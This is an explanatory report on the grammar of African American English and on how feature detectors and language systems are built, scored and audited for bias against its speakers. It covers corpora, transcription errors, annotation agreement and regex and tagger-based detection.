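# African American English in language technology: detecting its grammar in text and testing systems for bias against its speakers

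## The grammar of African American English and how a detector is scored

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English that many African Americans speak. Its pronunciation, grammar and vocabulary differ in part from those of Mainstream American English (MAE), the variety that US schools and media treat as standard. Wolfram and Schilling-Estes report in *American English*, a textbook on US dialects, that AAE has been the subject of more than five times as many publications as any other American dialect. AAE has its roots in the rural South under slavery, and the Great Migration of the early and mid twentieth century carried it to northern cities. Linguists still dispute how much of it descends from British dialects and how much from early contact between English and African or creole languages.

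Much of the grammar of African American English (AAE) shows up in writing, where programs can detect it. A speaker of AAE may say "she tall" where Mainstream American English (MAE) requires "she is tall", or "I ain't see nobody" where MAE has "I didn't see anybody". A feature detector is a program that reports whether a passage contains a given grammatical feature. Anyone who builds or evaluates one needs exact definitions of the features and a way to count the detector's mistakes.

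### Names and speakers

Three names for the variety are in current use, and they do not always cover the same people. ORAAL, a University of Oregon website, collects definitions from scholars who use each of them. John Rickford uses African American Vernacular English (AAVE) only for the nonstandard forms of casual conversation, and African American English (AAE) for the full range of what African Americans speak, including standard varieties. Erica Britt and Tracey Weldon use AAE partly because most speakers see themselves as speakers of English. ORAAL itself prefers African American Language (AAL), an intentionally broad term for all language use in African American communities. Dataset labels are therefore worth checking, since a dataset labelled AAVE may hold only casual, strongly vernacular speech, while one labelled AAL may include people who rarely use nonstandard verb forms. The names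 are close to interchangeable when describing grammatical features, so this report uses AAE.

Some African Americans grow up with AAE as their native variety, while others learn it as a second variety or use it only in close networks, according to *African American English*, a survey chapter by the linguist Lisa Green in APiCS Online. AAE varies by region. In southwest Louisiana it can share patterns with Louisiana Creole, and in Appalachia it can share patterns with speech in parts of North Carolina. Speakers in places as far apart as Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Meadville, Mississippi, still share a common core.

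Class and social ties also affect how people speak. Rickford (2015), in *African American Vernacular English in California*, recounts Mitchell-Kernan's 1971 comparison of two women, Rita and Esther. Rita lived below the poverty level and dealt almost entirely with people inside her community, while Esther earned more and knew many professionals outside it. Mitchell-Kernan attributed the difference in their speech to these circumstances. People of all ages speak AAE, but researchers in the 1960s and 1970s concentrated on adolescent boys in inner cities. Green suspects that this focus helped establish the public image of AAE as street slang.

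### The features

The copula is the verb "be" when it links a subject to a description, as in "she is tall". Speakers of AAE may leave it out, and may also leave out the "be" in verb forms such as "is running". This omission is called zero copula, copula absence or copula deletion. Labov (1969), in *Contraction, Deletion, and Inherent Variability of the English Copula*, worked out where it can occur. He used long-term recordings of six groups of boys and teenagers in South Central Harlem, many of them made while the boys talked among themselves, and interviews with 20 working-class adults. Zero copula occurred before nouns ("She the first one started us off"), adjectives ("he wild"), places ("We on tape"), the word "not" ("They not caught"), verbs in -ing, and "gonna".

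In other positions the same speakers kept "be" almost without exception:

- in the past tense: "I was small";
- in "I'm", which made up well over 99% of cases;
- after a modal or "to", and in commands: "You got to be good", "Be cool";
- under emphasis: "He is a expert";
- at the end of a clause: "That's what he is".

"It's", "that's" and "what's" also mostly kept a trace of the verb, in pronunciations such as "tha's".

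Labov's rule is that AAE can drop "is" or "are" exactly where MAE can contract it. MAE has "he's wild", so AAE can have "he wild". Nobody says "He's as nice as he says he's" or "He's as nice as he says he", because only an unstressed "be" can contract, and "be" is stressed when it is emphasized or ends a clause. According to Labov, AAE keeps the contraction "I'm" because it has processes that remove a final z or r sound but none that removes a final m. He also found sentences that seemed to break the rule, such as "All I knowed, that I was in the hospital". White speakers also drop the verb there, and he attributed these cases to a separate process, so a missing "be" is not always an AAE zero copula.

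Negative concord is the use of two or more negative words in one clause to express a single negation. ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns* gives an example with four negative words, from a recorded interview: "I ain't never had no money no way". In the inverted form, the negated auxiliary moves to the front, so "No game don't last all night" becomes "Don't no game last all night". This sentence has the word order of a question but is a statement.

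Two features concern agreement between subject and verb. Third-person -s absence is the lack of the -s ending on a present-tense verb with a third-person singular subject, as in "she walk" for "she walks". "Don't" for "doesn't" also counts. The feature is hard to identify in text with some verbs, since "he come down here" could be present or past. Is/was generalisation is the use of "is" or "was" with a plural subject. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) give the example "what they was doing" in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*.

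The most distinctive part of the grammar is a set of small words before the verb that show how an event unfolds in time. Habitual "be", which never changes its form, marks something that recurs. "Sue be singing" means that she usually sings, and a speaker can say it while Sue is asleep. Its negative is "Sue don't be singing". Green's example "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" is acceptable because it generalizes over many churches, but "The baptismal pool be behind the choir stands" is not, because a single pool's position does not recur. The "be" in "You got to be good" is spelled the same way but does not have the habitual meaning.

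Completive "done" marks an event as finished, with its result in place, so "Bruce done left" means he has already left. It is unstressed and comes only before verbs, unlike the ordinary participle in "she has done farm work".

Remote past "been" puts an event, or the start of one, far back in time. "Sue BIN singing" means she started long ago and still sings, while "Sue BIN sung" means she sang a long time ago. Linguists write it in capitals because speakers stress it, and an unstressed "been" lacks the "long ago" meaning. Ordinary spelling does not show stress, so a program that reads only text has to infer the meaning from the surrounding words, which often contain no clue.

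"Ain't" stands for "isn't", "aren't", "hasn't" and "haven't" in many dialects. In AAE it can also stand for "didn't", as in "I ain't know what Freaknik was". "He ain't left" can mean either that he hasn't left or that he didn't leave.

Features also occur together. One speaker on ORAAL's page says, "He don't yell at you or nothing. He nice." Those nine words contain an absent -s, negative concord and a zero copula.

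### Optional for speakers, shared with other dialects

No speaker uses these features every time the grammar allows. Every speaker Labov studied varied between "he wild", "he's wild" and "he is wild". How often a speaker uses the features also depends on the situation. Rickford and McNair-Knox recorded a young woman they called Foxy Boston with two interviewers, and *You Know My Steez*, a later study of speech style, gives their 1994 counts. She dropped the copula in 197 of 283 possible places (70%) with a familiar Black interviewer, and in 70 of 176 (40%) with an unfamiliar white interviewer. The interviewers differed in both race and familiarity, so the comparison does not separate the effects of race and familiarity. Either way, a text without the features may come from a fluent speaker of AAE on a formal occasion.

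Most of the features also occur outside AAE. ORAAL describes negative concord in AAE as no different from that in other vernacular dialects, and notes a completive "done" in Southern white English. Habitual "be", long a textbook marker of AAE, has also been recorded among white speakers.

Black and Southern white speakers differ largely in how often they use zero copula, the dropping of "is" or "are". Southern white speakers often drop "are", though less often than Black speakers do, and they also drop "is" before "gonna". In other positions, Wolfram and Schilling-Estes put Southern white speakers' rate of dropping "is" below 5%, compared with figures such as 50% for African Americans. Rickford (1991), in *Rappin on the Copula Coffin*, reports 80% or more among African American vernacular speakers. These figures support the claim that dropping "is" is very rare outside AAE, but not ORAAL's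 stronger claim that it is unique to AAE. Wolfram and Schilling-Estes say that the combination of features is what makes AAE special, which seems the safer position.

Detecting a feature of AAE, such as the zero copula in "she tall", does not prove the speaker's race. African Americans who grow up in white communities talk like their neighbours, and white people who learn their English among speakers of AAE pick up its features. Listeners who hear a recording correctly identify African American speakers about 80% of the time, but the rate for individual speakers ranges from under 5% to over 95%. Listeners may rely on vowels and voice quality as much as on grammar, and those sounds are missing from text.

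### Reasons to detect them

Linguists want detectors because finding and classifying examples by hand is slow, and studies like *You Know My Steez* rest on hundreds of them. *Considering Performance in the Automated and Manual Coding of Sociolinguistic Variables* compares machine with human coding of one pronunciation feature, the choice between "-ing" and "-in'", in interviews from Washington, DC. Dataset auditors use detectors to find out how much AAE a collection contains and whether a filter has removed it. Other researchers use them to test commercial systems; De Timmerman and colleagues, for instance, ran a detector over conversational turns written by commercial language models to see how often AAE features appeared.

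The audits and tests reflect a worry about two kinds of harm, which De Timmerman and colleagues take from a 2020 paper by Su Lin Blodgett and co-authors. A representational harm occurs when a system demeans a social group, portrays it less favourably than others or fails to recognise that it exists. A writing assistant that marks "he be working" as a mistake would do this, because it treats a rule of grammar as carelessness. An allocational harm occurs when people lose services, opportunities or other resources. Wolfram and Schilling-Estes describe a case that did not involve computers, in which landlords told callers who sounded African American that advertised flats had gone, then invited white-sounding callers to view them. Representational harm can lead to allocational harm, for example when a customer-service system misreads a request in AAE and the customer goes without help.

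### Scoring a detector

To score a detector, someone first labels a set of texts by hand, and these gold labels are treated as correct. Each text falls into one of four groups. A text that contains the feature is a true positive if the detector flags it and a false negative if the detector misses it. A text that lacks the feature is a false positive if the detector flags it and a true negative otherwise. The table below uses invented counts for one zero-copula detector on two collections of 1,000 sentences each.

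| | How to compute it | Collection A | Collection B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | count | 40 | 240 |
| False negatives (FN) | count | 10 | 60 |
| False positives (FP) | count | 38 | 28 |
| True negatives (TN) | count | 912 | 672 |
| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / all sentences | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.51 | 0.90 |
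| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Prevalence is the share of texts in which the feature occurs. Recall is the share of instances of the feature that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its positive calls that are correct. The false positive rate is the share of texts without the feature that the detector wrongly flags. F1 combines precision and recall and stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector with perfect precision and a recall of 0.10 gets an F1 of 0.18. Accuracy, the share of all sentences that the detector gets right, is nearly useless here because the detector reaches 95.2% in collection A and a program that never flagged anything would reach 95.0%.

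In both collections, the detector finds 80% of the real cases and wrongly flags 4% of the rest. Yet almost half its flags in A are wrong, because real cases are much rarer there. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without the prevalence. Raw flag counts can also be misleading. The detector flags 7.8% of A and 26.8% of B, a gap of 19 percentage points, when the true gap is 25. All these figures pool speakers, so a good overall score can hide higher error rates for some groups.

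Real collections tend to look like A. De Timmerman and colleagues labelled 500 conversational turns and found negative concord in 12 (2.4%) and zero copula in 32 (6.4%), with three other features in between. When they grouped the same turns into 100 segments of five, each feature appeared in 11% to 30% of segments. Scores for turns are therefore not comparable with scores for segments.

Linguists often use another measure, the share of the places where a feature could occur in which it does. Foxy Boston, for example, dropped "be" in 197 of 283 possible places. Labov warned that such a count must leave out places where speakers never drop "be", as in "that's what he is". Including them would make the reported rate well below the real one.

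Studies of several features often average the per-feature scores into one macro score, which gives a rare feature as much weight as a common one. Scores for rare features are also the least certain. Habitual be, for example, occurred in only 12 of the 100 segments. One classifier that De Timmerman and colleagues tested found 11 of them, a recall of 0.92 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 1.00.

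## Choosing texts and labelling features by hand

A detector's measured precision and recall depend on the texts collected and the gold labels people wrote by hand. Researchers studying AAE mostly use recorded interviews, social media posts, song lyrics and synthetic AAE, which is MAE text that a program has rewritten. Each of these sources leaves out part of how people speak, and interview transcripts also contain errors.

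### Recorded interviews

In 2018, the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL) became the first public corpus of African American speech. It contains recordings and transcripts of over 220 interviews from places such as Detroit, Atlanta and Rochester, New York, with speakers born between 1888 and 2005. The transcripts are time-aligned, meaning each stretch of text is marked with its position in the recording, so an annotator can go straight to the matching audio.

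Speakers may shift towards MAE with an interviewer who is unfamiliar or not African American, as Foxy Boston seems to have done. De Timmerman and colleagues therefore kept only interviews in which an African American interviewer had a close relationship with the speaker. That left 48 interviews from four places, with speakers born between 1936 and 1999. The restriction probably raised the share of AAE features, but it excluded the oldest speakers and all the Detroit interviews.

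The Joel Buchanan Archive at the University of Florida is larger, with more than 600 interviews, about 6.5 million words and 1,100 hours of audio from Florida and the wider Southeast (Moeller, Davis and colleagues, 2024, *Compiling a corpus of African American Language from oral histories*). The interviewers wanted to document people's lives, not to represent speakers of AAE, and they found interviewees by asking participants to recommend others. Some interviewees may not speak AAE at all. Moeller and colleagues looked for people who used AAE consistently, chose 58 interviews with sound quality in mind, and had fully labelled 16 when they published. Even in this selection, the number of features ranged from none in one interview to 42 in another.

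### Tweets, lyrics and synthetic AAE

Previlon, Rozet and colleagues (2024) point out in *Leveraging Syntactic Dependencies in Disambiguation* that most research on AAE in language technology uses internet text, especially tweets. Tweets carry dates and sometimes locations, and people write them without an interviewer present. There are millions of them, which gives researchers plenty of data but also makes it hard to filter. Baxter explains in *Extracting Non-Standard Varieties via the Twitter API* that a search for habitual "be" also returns ordinary uses of "be", too many to remove by hand. Tweets also lack sound, and researchers often cannot verify who wrote them.

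The lyrics in this research are mostly hip hop. De Timmerman and colleagues say that lyrics and posts are often stylised or performative, so writers may use a feature for effect or more often than they would in conversation.

Researchers can also create synthetic AAE instead of searching for real examples. *VALUE* (2022), by Caleb Ziems and colleagues, uses written rules to convert GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, into AAE. Eleven of the rules are new. Each test item then has two versions with the same correct answer, and researchers can add one AAE feature at a time to see which ones cause errors.

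Such text seems easier for language models than AAE written by people. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 test questions in programming, mathematics, logic and planning. The speakers had to leave numbers, names and code unchanged but could rephrase the rest and add fillers. A second speaker checked that each rewrite sounded natural, and non-speakers checked that it kept the essential information. The models' average accuracy fell from 59.7% on the MAE questions to 52.9% on the AAE ones.

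Lin and colleagues also used rules to insert AAE features into the MAE questions at increasing densities, then tested five models on the altered questions. Scores generally fell as the density rose. But for four of the models, even the densest version generally lowered scores much less than the human rewrites did. The exception was Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

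Their explanation is that rules miss whole phrases and conversational habits. For example, speakers wrote "wrap it up" where the original had "encode the answer", and "up" was one of the five items that best separated the two versions. The comparison therefore does not isolate grammar. One rewritten programming question includes "Aight, Listen" and "feel me?", which no grammatical rule would add. Paid rewrites also differ from spontaneous speech. One mathematics question uses "How much money John be missin'" about a single school trip, where habitual "be" in its strict sense does not fit.

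Synthetic text is still useful for measuring how one feature affects a model, but it is a poor test of a detector, which may only be detecting the patterns that the rewriting rules inserted.

### Errors in human transcripts

Transcribers mishear AAE and sometimes correct it. The clearest evidence comes from *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019), which tested court reporters in Philadelphia. They must be 95% or 98% accurate to be certified, depending on the organisation. A blog post of the same title by Jones and Kalbfeld describes the design. The 27 reporters made up a third of the city's official pool. Nine native AAE speakers from Philadelphia, Harlem and Jersey City read out 83 sentences from real speech, with features such as zero copula, negative concord, habitual "be" and stressed "been". The reporters heard each sentence twice, at high volume, then had ten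 seconds to write it down and paraphrase it in "classroom English".

The reporters got 82.9% of words and 59.5% of whole sentences right, and none reached 95%. In 31% of the 2,241 transcriptions (27 reporters times 83 sentences), errors changed who, what, when or where. For example, "He a delivery man" became "he's Larry, man". The reporters paraphrased about a third of the sentences correctly, though the post also gives a failure rate of 77%, which does not match that figure. Black reporters did not do significantly better than white reporters, and years on the job made no significant difference.

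The reporters said the sound was better than they were used to, which made the test easier than court in one way, but the lack of context for the sentences made it harder. Jones and Kalbfeld compare the scores with the certification standard, which is based mainly on the speech of lawyers and judges, rather than with the same reporters' work on MAE sentences. The study therefore shows that accuracy on AAE was low but doesn't measure the exact gap between the two varieties. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the researchers want certification to include a test on AAE.

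Oral history transcripts have similar problems. Moeller and colleagues compared 14 first-draft transcripts from the Joel Buchanan Archive with the audio and counted 1,041 errors, nearly half of them substitutions. For example, transcribers changed "That name escape me" to "that name escaped me", which hides a verb without its -s. The audio contained 38 instances of the features being studied, and the transcribers got 31 of them right. They kept every case of negative concord and completive "done" but got zero copula wrong three times. Twice they wrote a feature that the speaker hadn't used, as when "I'd be passing by" became "I be passing by". Even a perfect detector working from these drafts could find only 82% of the features in the speech, although 38 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

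Some changes are deliberate, because oral historians care most about content. Some transcription guides recommend supplying a missing third-person -s, on the theory that speakers drop it when they hurry. A 2016 guide from the Florida programme gives the opposite instruction: "do not change improper grammar said by the speaker." None of the guides that Moeller and colleagues examined had a section on nonstandard grammar, though the Margaret Walker Center's *OH Transcription Style Guide* (2024) has one on AAE. Anyone who uses existing transcripts should find out which guide the transcribers followed and check a sample against the audio. Moeller and colleagues correct their transcripts wherever these misrepresent the features under study.

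### What to count

Annotators also have to decide what a label attaches to. Moeller and colleagues have them highlight the exact word or phrase. *Analysis of LLM as a grammatical feature tagger for African American English* (Porwal, Rozet and colleagues, 2025) uses a yes-or-no label for each sentence. De Timmerman and colleagues labelled turns, then scored detectors on segments of five turns. Highlighting takes the most work but is the most flexible, because researchers can later convert highlighted phrases into sentence or turn labels but can't do the reverse.

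Large units can also hide mistakes. A program may get credit for finding zero copula in a segment even if it identifies the wrong words. In the worst case in De Timmerman and colleagues' study, a model quoted text from a turn the linguist had marked for only 59% of its correct zero-copula labels.

Smaller units depend on the transcriber's punctuation. Some labels depend on clause boundaries. "I didn't ask you not to come", for example, is not negative concord, because its two negative words belong to different clauses. Tang, Moeller and Rozet, in *Automatic Detection of Morphosyntactic Dialect Features in African American English Oral Histories*, report that their detector performed poorly only where the transcripts left clause boundaries unclear. Human annotators working from the text face the same ambiguity.

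The denominator for a feature's rate is harder to settle when the feature is an absence. For habitual "be", an annotator can search for every "be" and decide which ones are habitual. In the CORAAL sample that Previlon and colleagues used, 517 of 4,529 instances of "be" (11%) were habitual. An annotator can't search for a missing "is" or "are", known as zero copula, and so has to read the whole text. To measure a speaker's rate of zero copula, as Labov did, the annotator also has to mark every "is" and "are" that the speaker could have dropped but kept.

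Suppose a speaker could drop "is" or "are" in 50 places in a 400-sentence interview and does so in 20 of them, each in a different sentence. The speaker drops the verb in 5% of all sentences and in 40% of the places where it could be dropped. An engineer can use the first rate to estimate how often the feature will appear in a detector's input, while the second describes the speaker's grammar.

The same label may cover different things in different datasets. Previlon and colleagues count "I be the truth" and "New Haven be lit" as habitual "be", although the first expresses identity and the second emphasis, because the sentence structure is the same. The Florida group's label "person/number disagreement" covers "he want" and, in Porwal and colleagues' paper, "we was". De Timmerman and colleagues treat those as two separate features. Anyone combining such datasets has to relabel part of them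 first.

### Annotators and agreement

The Florida annotators are students who are native or near-native speakers of English, but not necessarily of AAE. They watch short training videos, do exercises and must pass a test before they work alone. They listen to the recording as they label, and go through each interview several times, looking for one or two features at a time. Porwal and colleagues cite a 2025 publication from the group for the full guidelines.

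Annotators most need the audio to label the stressed "been" that marks the remote past. But when a detector that reads only text is scored against those labels, it is penalized for missing uses of "been" that can't be identified without the audio.

Even with the audio, some features are hard to label. Moeller and colleagues' annotators had most trouble with remote past "been" and with existential "it", as in "it was so many of us" for "there were so many of us". Negative concord seemed to be the easiest. A class of students with shorter training independently labelled the same 16 interviews and found a similar distribution of features. This is reassuring, but the two teams could have marked different sentences and still found similar distributions.

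A better check compares the labels one by one. Percentage agreement is misleading for rare features, just as accuracy is. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If p is the observed agreement and c is the chance agreement, kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

If two annotators each found negative concord in 12 of 500 turns but had only 6 of those turns in common, they would agree on 488 turns, or 97.6%. Chance alone would produce 95.3% agreement, so kappa would be only 0.49.

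De Timmerman and colleagues could not make this check because they had only one annotator, a linguist with expertise in AAE grammar who did not speak AAE, to label all 500 turns. They chose features with well-established definitions to reduce the risk of error, and acknowledge that native speakers might judge some cases differently.

Porwal and colleagues had at least one annotator label each interview, and reviewed the labels again while building their detectors. If such a review concentrates on sentences where the detector and the annotator disagree, it can miss mistakes that both made. Moeller and colleagues propose a shortcut in which a program suggests cases of habitual "be" and annotators only confirm or reject them. This saves time, but annotators never see the instances that the program misses, so the labels would be unreliable for measuring recall.

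### How few examples a sample yields

In the table, the first column gives the number of De Timmerman and colleagues' 500 turns that contain the feature, and the second gives the number of times it occurs in Moeller and colleagues' 16 interviews, so the columns are not directly comparable.

| Feature | De Timmerman and colleagues (turns) | Moeller and colleagues (instances) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero copula | 32 | 87 |
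| Is/was generalisation | 31 | no separate label |
| Third-person -s absence | 17 | 76 |
| Habitual "be" | 14 | 3 |
| Negative concord | 12 | 43 |
| Existential "it" | not labelled | 40 |
| Completive "done" | not labelled | 7 |
| Remote past "been" | not labelled | 2 |

Only 12 turns were labelled as containing negative concord, so each one a detector misses lowers its recall by about eight percentage points, and a single doubtful label can change recall by as much. Finding 100 such turns at the same rate would require labelling about 4,200 turns, a quarter of those in the 48 interviews. The Florida pilot had too few cases of remote past "been" to test a detector.

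Researchers often respond by choosing sentences instead of sampling them at random. Porwal and colleagues fixed the ratio of positive to negative examples and required every sentence to contain a "be" or a negative word, so a detector could not succeed just by spotting the word. This makes the negative examples suitably difficult, but it changes how common the feature is. About four fifths of their 198 sentences for negative concord contain it. A program that flagged every sentence would have a precision of about 0.81 on that set, but 0.024 on De Timmerman and colleagues' turns. Selected sentences are useful for training a detector or comparing several, but measuring a detector's precision in real use also requires a random sample of the texts it will process.

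## Finding features with search patterns and written rules

The simplest feature detector is a text search. Someone writes a pattern for the feature, and a program reports every passage that matches. This method needs no training data, and anyone can see from the pattern why a passage matched. It works much better for a feature with a fixed form, such as "ain't", than for one that consists of a missing word.

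### Searching for words

Programmers usually write such searches as regular expressions, a notation in which certain symbols stand for kinds of characters. In the patterns below, `\w*` stands for any run of letters, `\b` for the edge of a word and `|` for "or". Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, published this one for zero copula:

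`(\bthey|\bwe|\bshe|\bhe) \w*?ing \b`

The pattern matches "they", "we", "she" or "he", followed by a word ending in "ing", a space and the start of another word. It finds "he singing in the choir" but misses "she tall", because "tall" does not end in "ing". As printed, it also misses "he singing" at the very end of a text. It wrongly flags "they bring food", because "bring" ends in "ing", and "was he singing in church", where the form of "be" comes before the pronoun. It also matches "she sing in the choir", although the feature in that sentence is an absent -s. The pattern covers one of the six positions in which Labov found zero copula.

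Their pattern for negative concord is:

`n't (no\w*)|n't (?:nobody|anybody)`

The pattern requires the second negative word to come directly after "n't", so it finds "ain't nobody" but misses "I ain't step on no dog" and "I ain't see nobody". It even misses "I ain't never had no money no way", which has four negative words. It also flags "didn't notice", because "notice" begins with "no", and its second half flags "Didn't anybody call?", an ordinary MAE question.

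Some mistakes of this kind are easy to fix. The published pattern for "ain't" is `ain'?t`, where the question mark makes the apostrophe optional. It also matches "paint" and "complaint" because it doesn't require a word boundary before the "a". Adding `\b` at the front would prevent those matches. But a similarly small change would not make a list of pronouns and endings find "she tall".

Deas and colleagues used these patterns to select texts rather than to count features. Texts rich in AAE had a better chance of entering their sample of 300, which took 50 from each of six sources such as tweets, interviews and hip-hop lyrics. A wrong match matters little for this purpose. But the sample favours the forms that the patterns match, so it probably has a larger share of sentences like "he singing in the choir", and a smaller share like "she tall", than the sources do.

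### Searching for parts of speech

A part-of-speech tagger labels each word as a pronoun, verb, adjective and so on, so one search pattern can cover every adjective. Stewart (2014), in *Now We Stronger Than Ever*, applied this method to tweets from the second half of 2013. Stewart's basic pattern for zero copula is a word that is not a verb, then a pronoun, then an adjective. It matches "now we stronger" but excludes "made me hot", because "made" is a verb. The basic pattern misses "he too cute", so Stewart added a version that allows an adverb before the adjective.

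The table shows the results of applying the basic pattern and the "ing" pattern to seven sentences, assuming that the tagger makes no mistakes and that the start of a text counts as "not a verb".

| Sentence | Zero copula? | "ing" pattern (Deas and colleagues) | Adjective pattern (Stewart) |
|---|---|---|---|
| he singing in the choir | yes | match | no match |
| she tall | yes | no match | match |
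| I know she tall | yes | no match | no match |
| my brother wild | yes | no match | no match |
| they bring food | no | match | no match |
| was he singing in church | no | match | no match |
| it made all of us happy | no | no match | match |

Running both patterns together would match two of the four real cases and all three false ones. The condition in Stewart's test that excludes "made me hot" also excludes real examples such as "I know she tall", because "know" is a verb.

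Stewart's pattern for negative concord matches "don't", "ain't" or "can't", followed by a verb and then "nobody", "nothing", "nowhere" or "no". It finds "I ain't see nobody". In this simplified form, it misses "I didn't see nobody", because "didn't" is not on the list, and wrongly flags "don't take no for an answer".

The zero-copula search flagged 45.62% of the 1.1 million users in the collection. Stewart called this rate impressive and suggested that AAE might be more widespread than earlier studies had predicted, but acknowledged that "no regular expression is free from error". False matches could account for much of the figure. After Stewart removed repeated messages, the collection held roughly 130 tweets per user. A pattern that wrongly flagged only 0.5% of tweets would flag 48% of users with 130 tweets each, even if none of them ever dropped a copula. The users' locations also suggest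 false matches. Flagged users tweeted from ZIP code areas that were on average 13.64% African American, compared with 13.67% for all users, while the figure for every other feature in the study was above the overall average.

Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, used search patterns to check a collection of tweets whose authors a statistical model had linked to African American neighbourhoods. They searched for a pronoun followed by "be" and a verb, and for "gone" (a future marker, as in "she gone dance") or "done" followed by a verb. The patterns included the spellings "b", "gne", "gon" and "dne", which a search for dictionary spellings would miss. The "be", "gone" and "done" patterns matched about 12, 14 and 9 times as often in this collection as in one that the model linked to white neighbourhoods.

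Ratios that large are good evidence that the collections differ in grammar. If false matches are equally common in both, they pull the ratio towards 1, so the real difference may be larger. But the ratios do not measure what share of the matches are correct. For example, "Should he be eating?" is a false match because it also contains a pronoun, "be" and a verb.

To exclude such sentences, Deas and colleagues counted "be", "done", "gone" or "been" as an AAE feature only if no auxiliary verb or preposition came before it in the same clause. They checked this using tags from spaCy, a free software library for analysing text. The rule counts "I done laughed" but not "she has done farm work". Taken literally, it also excludes "by noon he done left", because "by" is a preposition.

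### Searching within a clause

The hard part of finding negative concord is deciding how far apart the two negative words can be. A programmer could allow up to three words between "n't" and "no", which would find "I ain't step on no dog". The same pattern would also flag "I didn't say he had no money", where the two negative words belong to different clauses.

Porwal and colleagues' program finds a negative word, such as "not" or "nothing", then looks for another before the clause ends. It treats punctuation marks and conjunctions as the ends of clauses. On 198 labelled sentences, it had a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.99, with one false positive.

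That score is less impressive than it looks, because 162 of the 198 sentences contained negative concord. (These counts come from the paper's text. Its data table gives 161 and appears to have the column headings for its two features swapped.) A program that answered yes every time would also have a recall of 1.00, and its F1 for the positive class would be 2 × 162 / (2 × 162 + 36), or 0.90. Unlike that program, the rule correctly classified 35 of the 36 sentences without negative concord. One error in 36 is a false positive rate of 2.8%, but with so few sentences the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%.

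The difference affects precision in ordinary text. Suppose 200 sentences contain a negative word and 24 of them have negative concord. If the rule finds all 24 and wrongly flags 2.8% of the other 176, its precision is about 0.83. If it wrongly flags 14% of them, its precision is about 0.49. Porwal and colleagues wrote the rule after studying patterns in their annotated data, so the score may partly reflect sentences they had already seen.

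Applying the rule by hand reveals both false positives and false negatives. "I didn't ask you not to come" is not negative concord, but the rule as described would flag it because no punctuation or conjunction separates the two negative words. "He don't yell at you or nothing", from ORAAL's page, is negative concord, but the rule would miss it because "or" separates the negative words. The result also depends on how the transcriber punctuates. The rule would flag "No I didn't" but not "No, I didn't", which it treats as two clauses, although the speaker may have said the same thing.

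### Why high accuracy can mean little

Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, used spaCy to build detectors for seven features so they could compare human-written text with language model output. They checked the detectors on about 500 hand-labelled sentences from the CORAAL interviews. Accuracy was 0.96 for zero copula, 0.97 for negative concord and 1.00 for "ain't". It was 0.99 for habitual "be", completive "done", double comparatives ("more happier") and multiple modals ("might can").

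Those figures are hard to interpret, because ignoring every sentence also gives high accuracy when a feature is rare. Suppose that 20 of 500 sentences, or 4%, contain zero copula. Three very different detectors would then all score 0.96:

| Detector | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Missed cases | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0.96 | undefined | 0.00 |
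| Finds half the cases | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Finds every case | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The 4% is close to the figure for CORAAL as a whole, where Dunlap and McCoy's detector flagged zero copula in about 3.5% of sentences. All their other features except negative concord are rarer. The detectors flagged habitual "be" in about 30 of every 10,000 sentences and completive "done" in about 11. At those rates, 500 sentences drawn at random would contain one or two cases of habitual "be" and quite possibly none of "done", so an accuracy of 0.99 is not evidence that a detector can find either feature.

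There is also reason to doubt the counts for the more common features. In CORAAL, the detectors flagged negative concord in 5.1% of sentences, more often than zero copula. Human annotators found zero copula more often than negative concord, both in De Timmerman and colleagues' CORAAL sample and in Moeller and colleagues' Florida interviews. The studies used different interviews and units, which may explain some of the reversal. It could also arise if the detectors missed many zero copulas or flagged too many sentences for negative concord. Precision and recall for each feature, unlike accuracy, would show whether the detectors made these errors.

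### Errors from taggers and parsers

A rule that relies on tags can give wrong results when the tagger mislabels a word. In *Towards a Deep Multi-layered Dialectal Language Analysis*, Dacon (2022) ran the tagger from NLTK, a widely used programming toolkit, on the sentence "I aint neva did dat befo". The tagger labelled "neva" and "befo" as nouns and "dat" as an adjective. If it also labelled "dat" as an adjective in "I was with you dat night", Stewart's pattern would match "you dat" as a pronoun followed by an adjective and wrongly report a zero copula.

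The main measurements of this problem date from 2015 to 2018, so they show how large the effect could be but don't give error rates for current software. Jørgensen, Hovy and Søgaard (2015), in *Challenges of studying and processing dialects in social media*, had an annotator tag 100 sentences from tweets with AAE features and 100 from tweets without them, then scored three taggers.

| Tagger | Correct tags, AAE tweets | Correct tags, other tweets | Gap in points |
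|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, trained on news text | 61.4% | 74.5% | 13.1 |
| GATE, adapted to Twitter | 79.1% | 83.3% | 4.2 |
| ARK, adapted to Twitter | 77.5% | 77.9% | 0.4 |

The researchers had collected the AAE tweets by searching for spellings such as "brotha" and "dat", so the gaps probably reflect unfamiliar spelling more than grammar. Blodgett and her co-authors chose the ARK tagger for their 2016 searches because its accuracy was similar for both groups, although it got more than one tag in five wrong for each.

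Tagging errors compound when a pattern needs several correct tags, so a moderate gap in tagging accuracy can become a wide gap in the detector's accuracy. If the Stanford tagger's mistakes were independent, it would tag three words in a row correctly about 23% of the time in the AAE tweets and 41% of the time in the others. These figures are rough, because real mistakes cluster and pronouns are easier to tag than most words.

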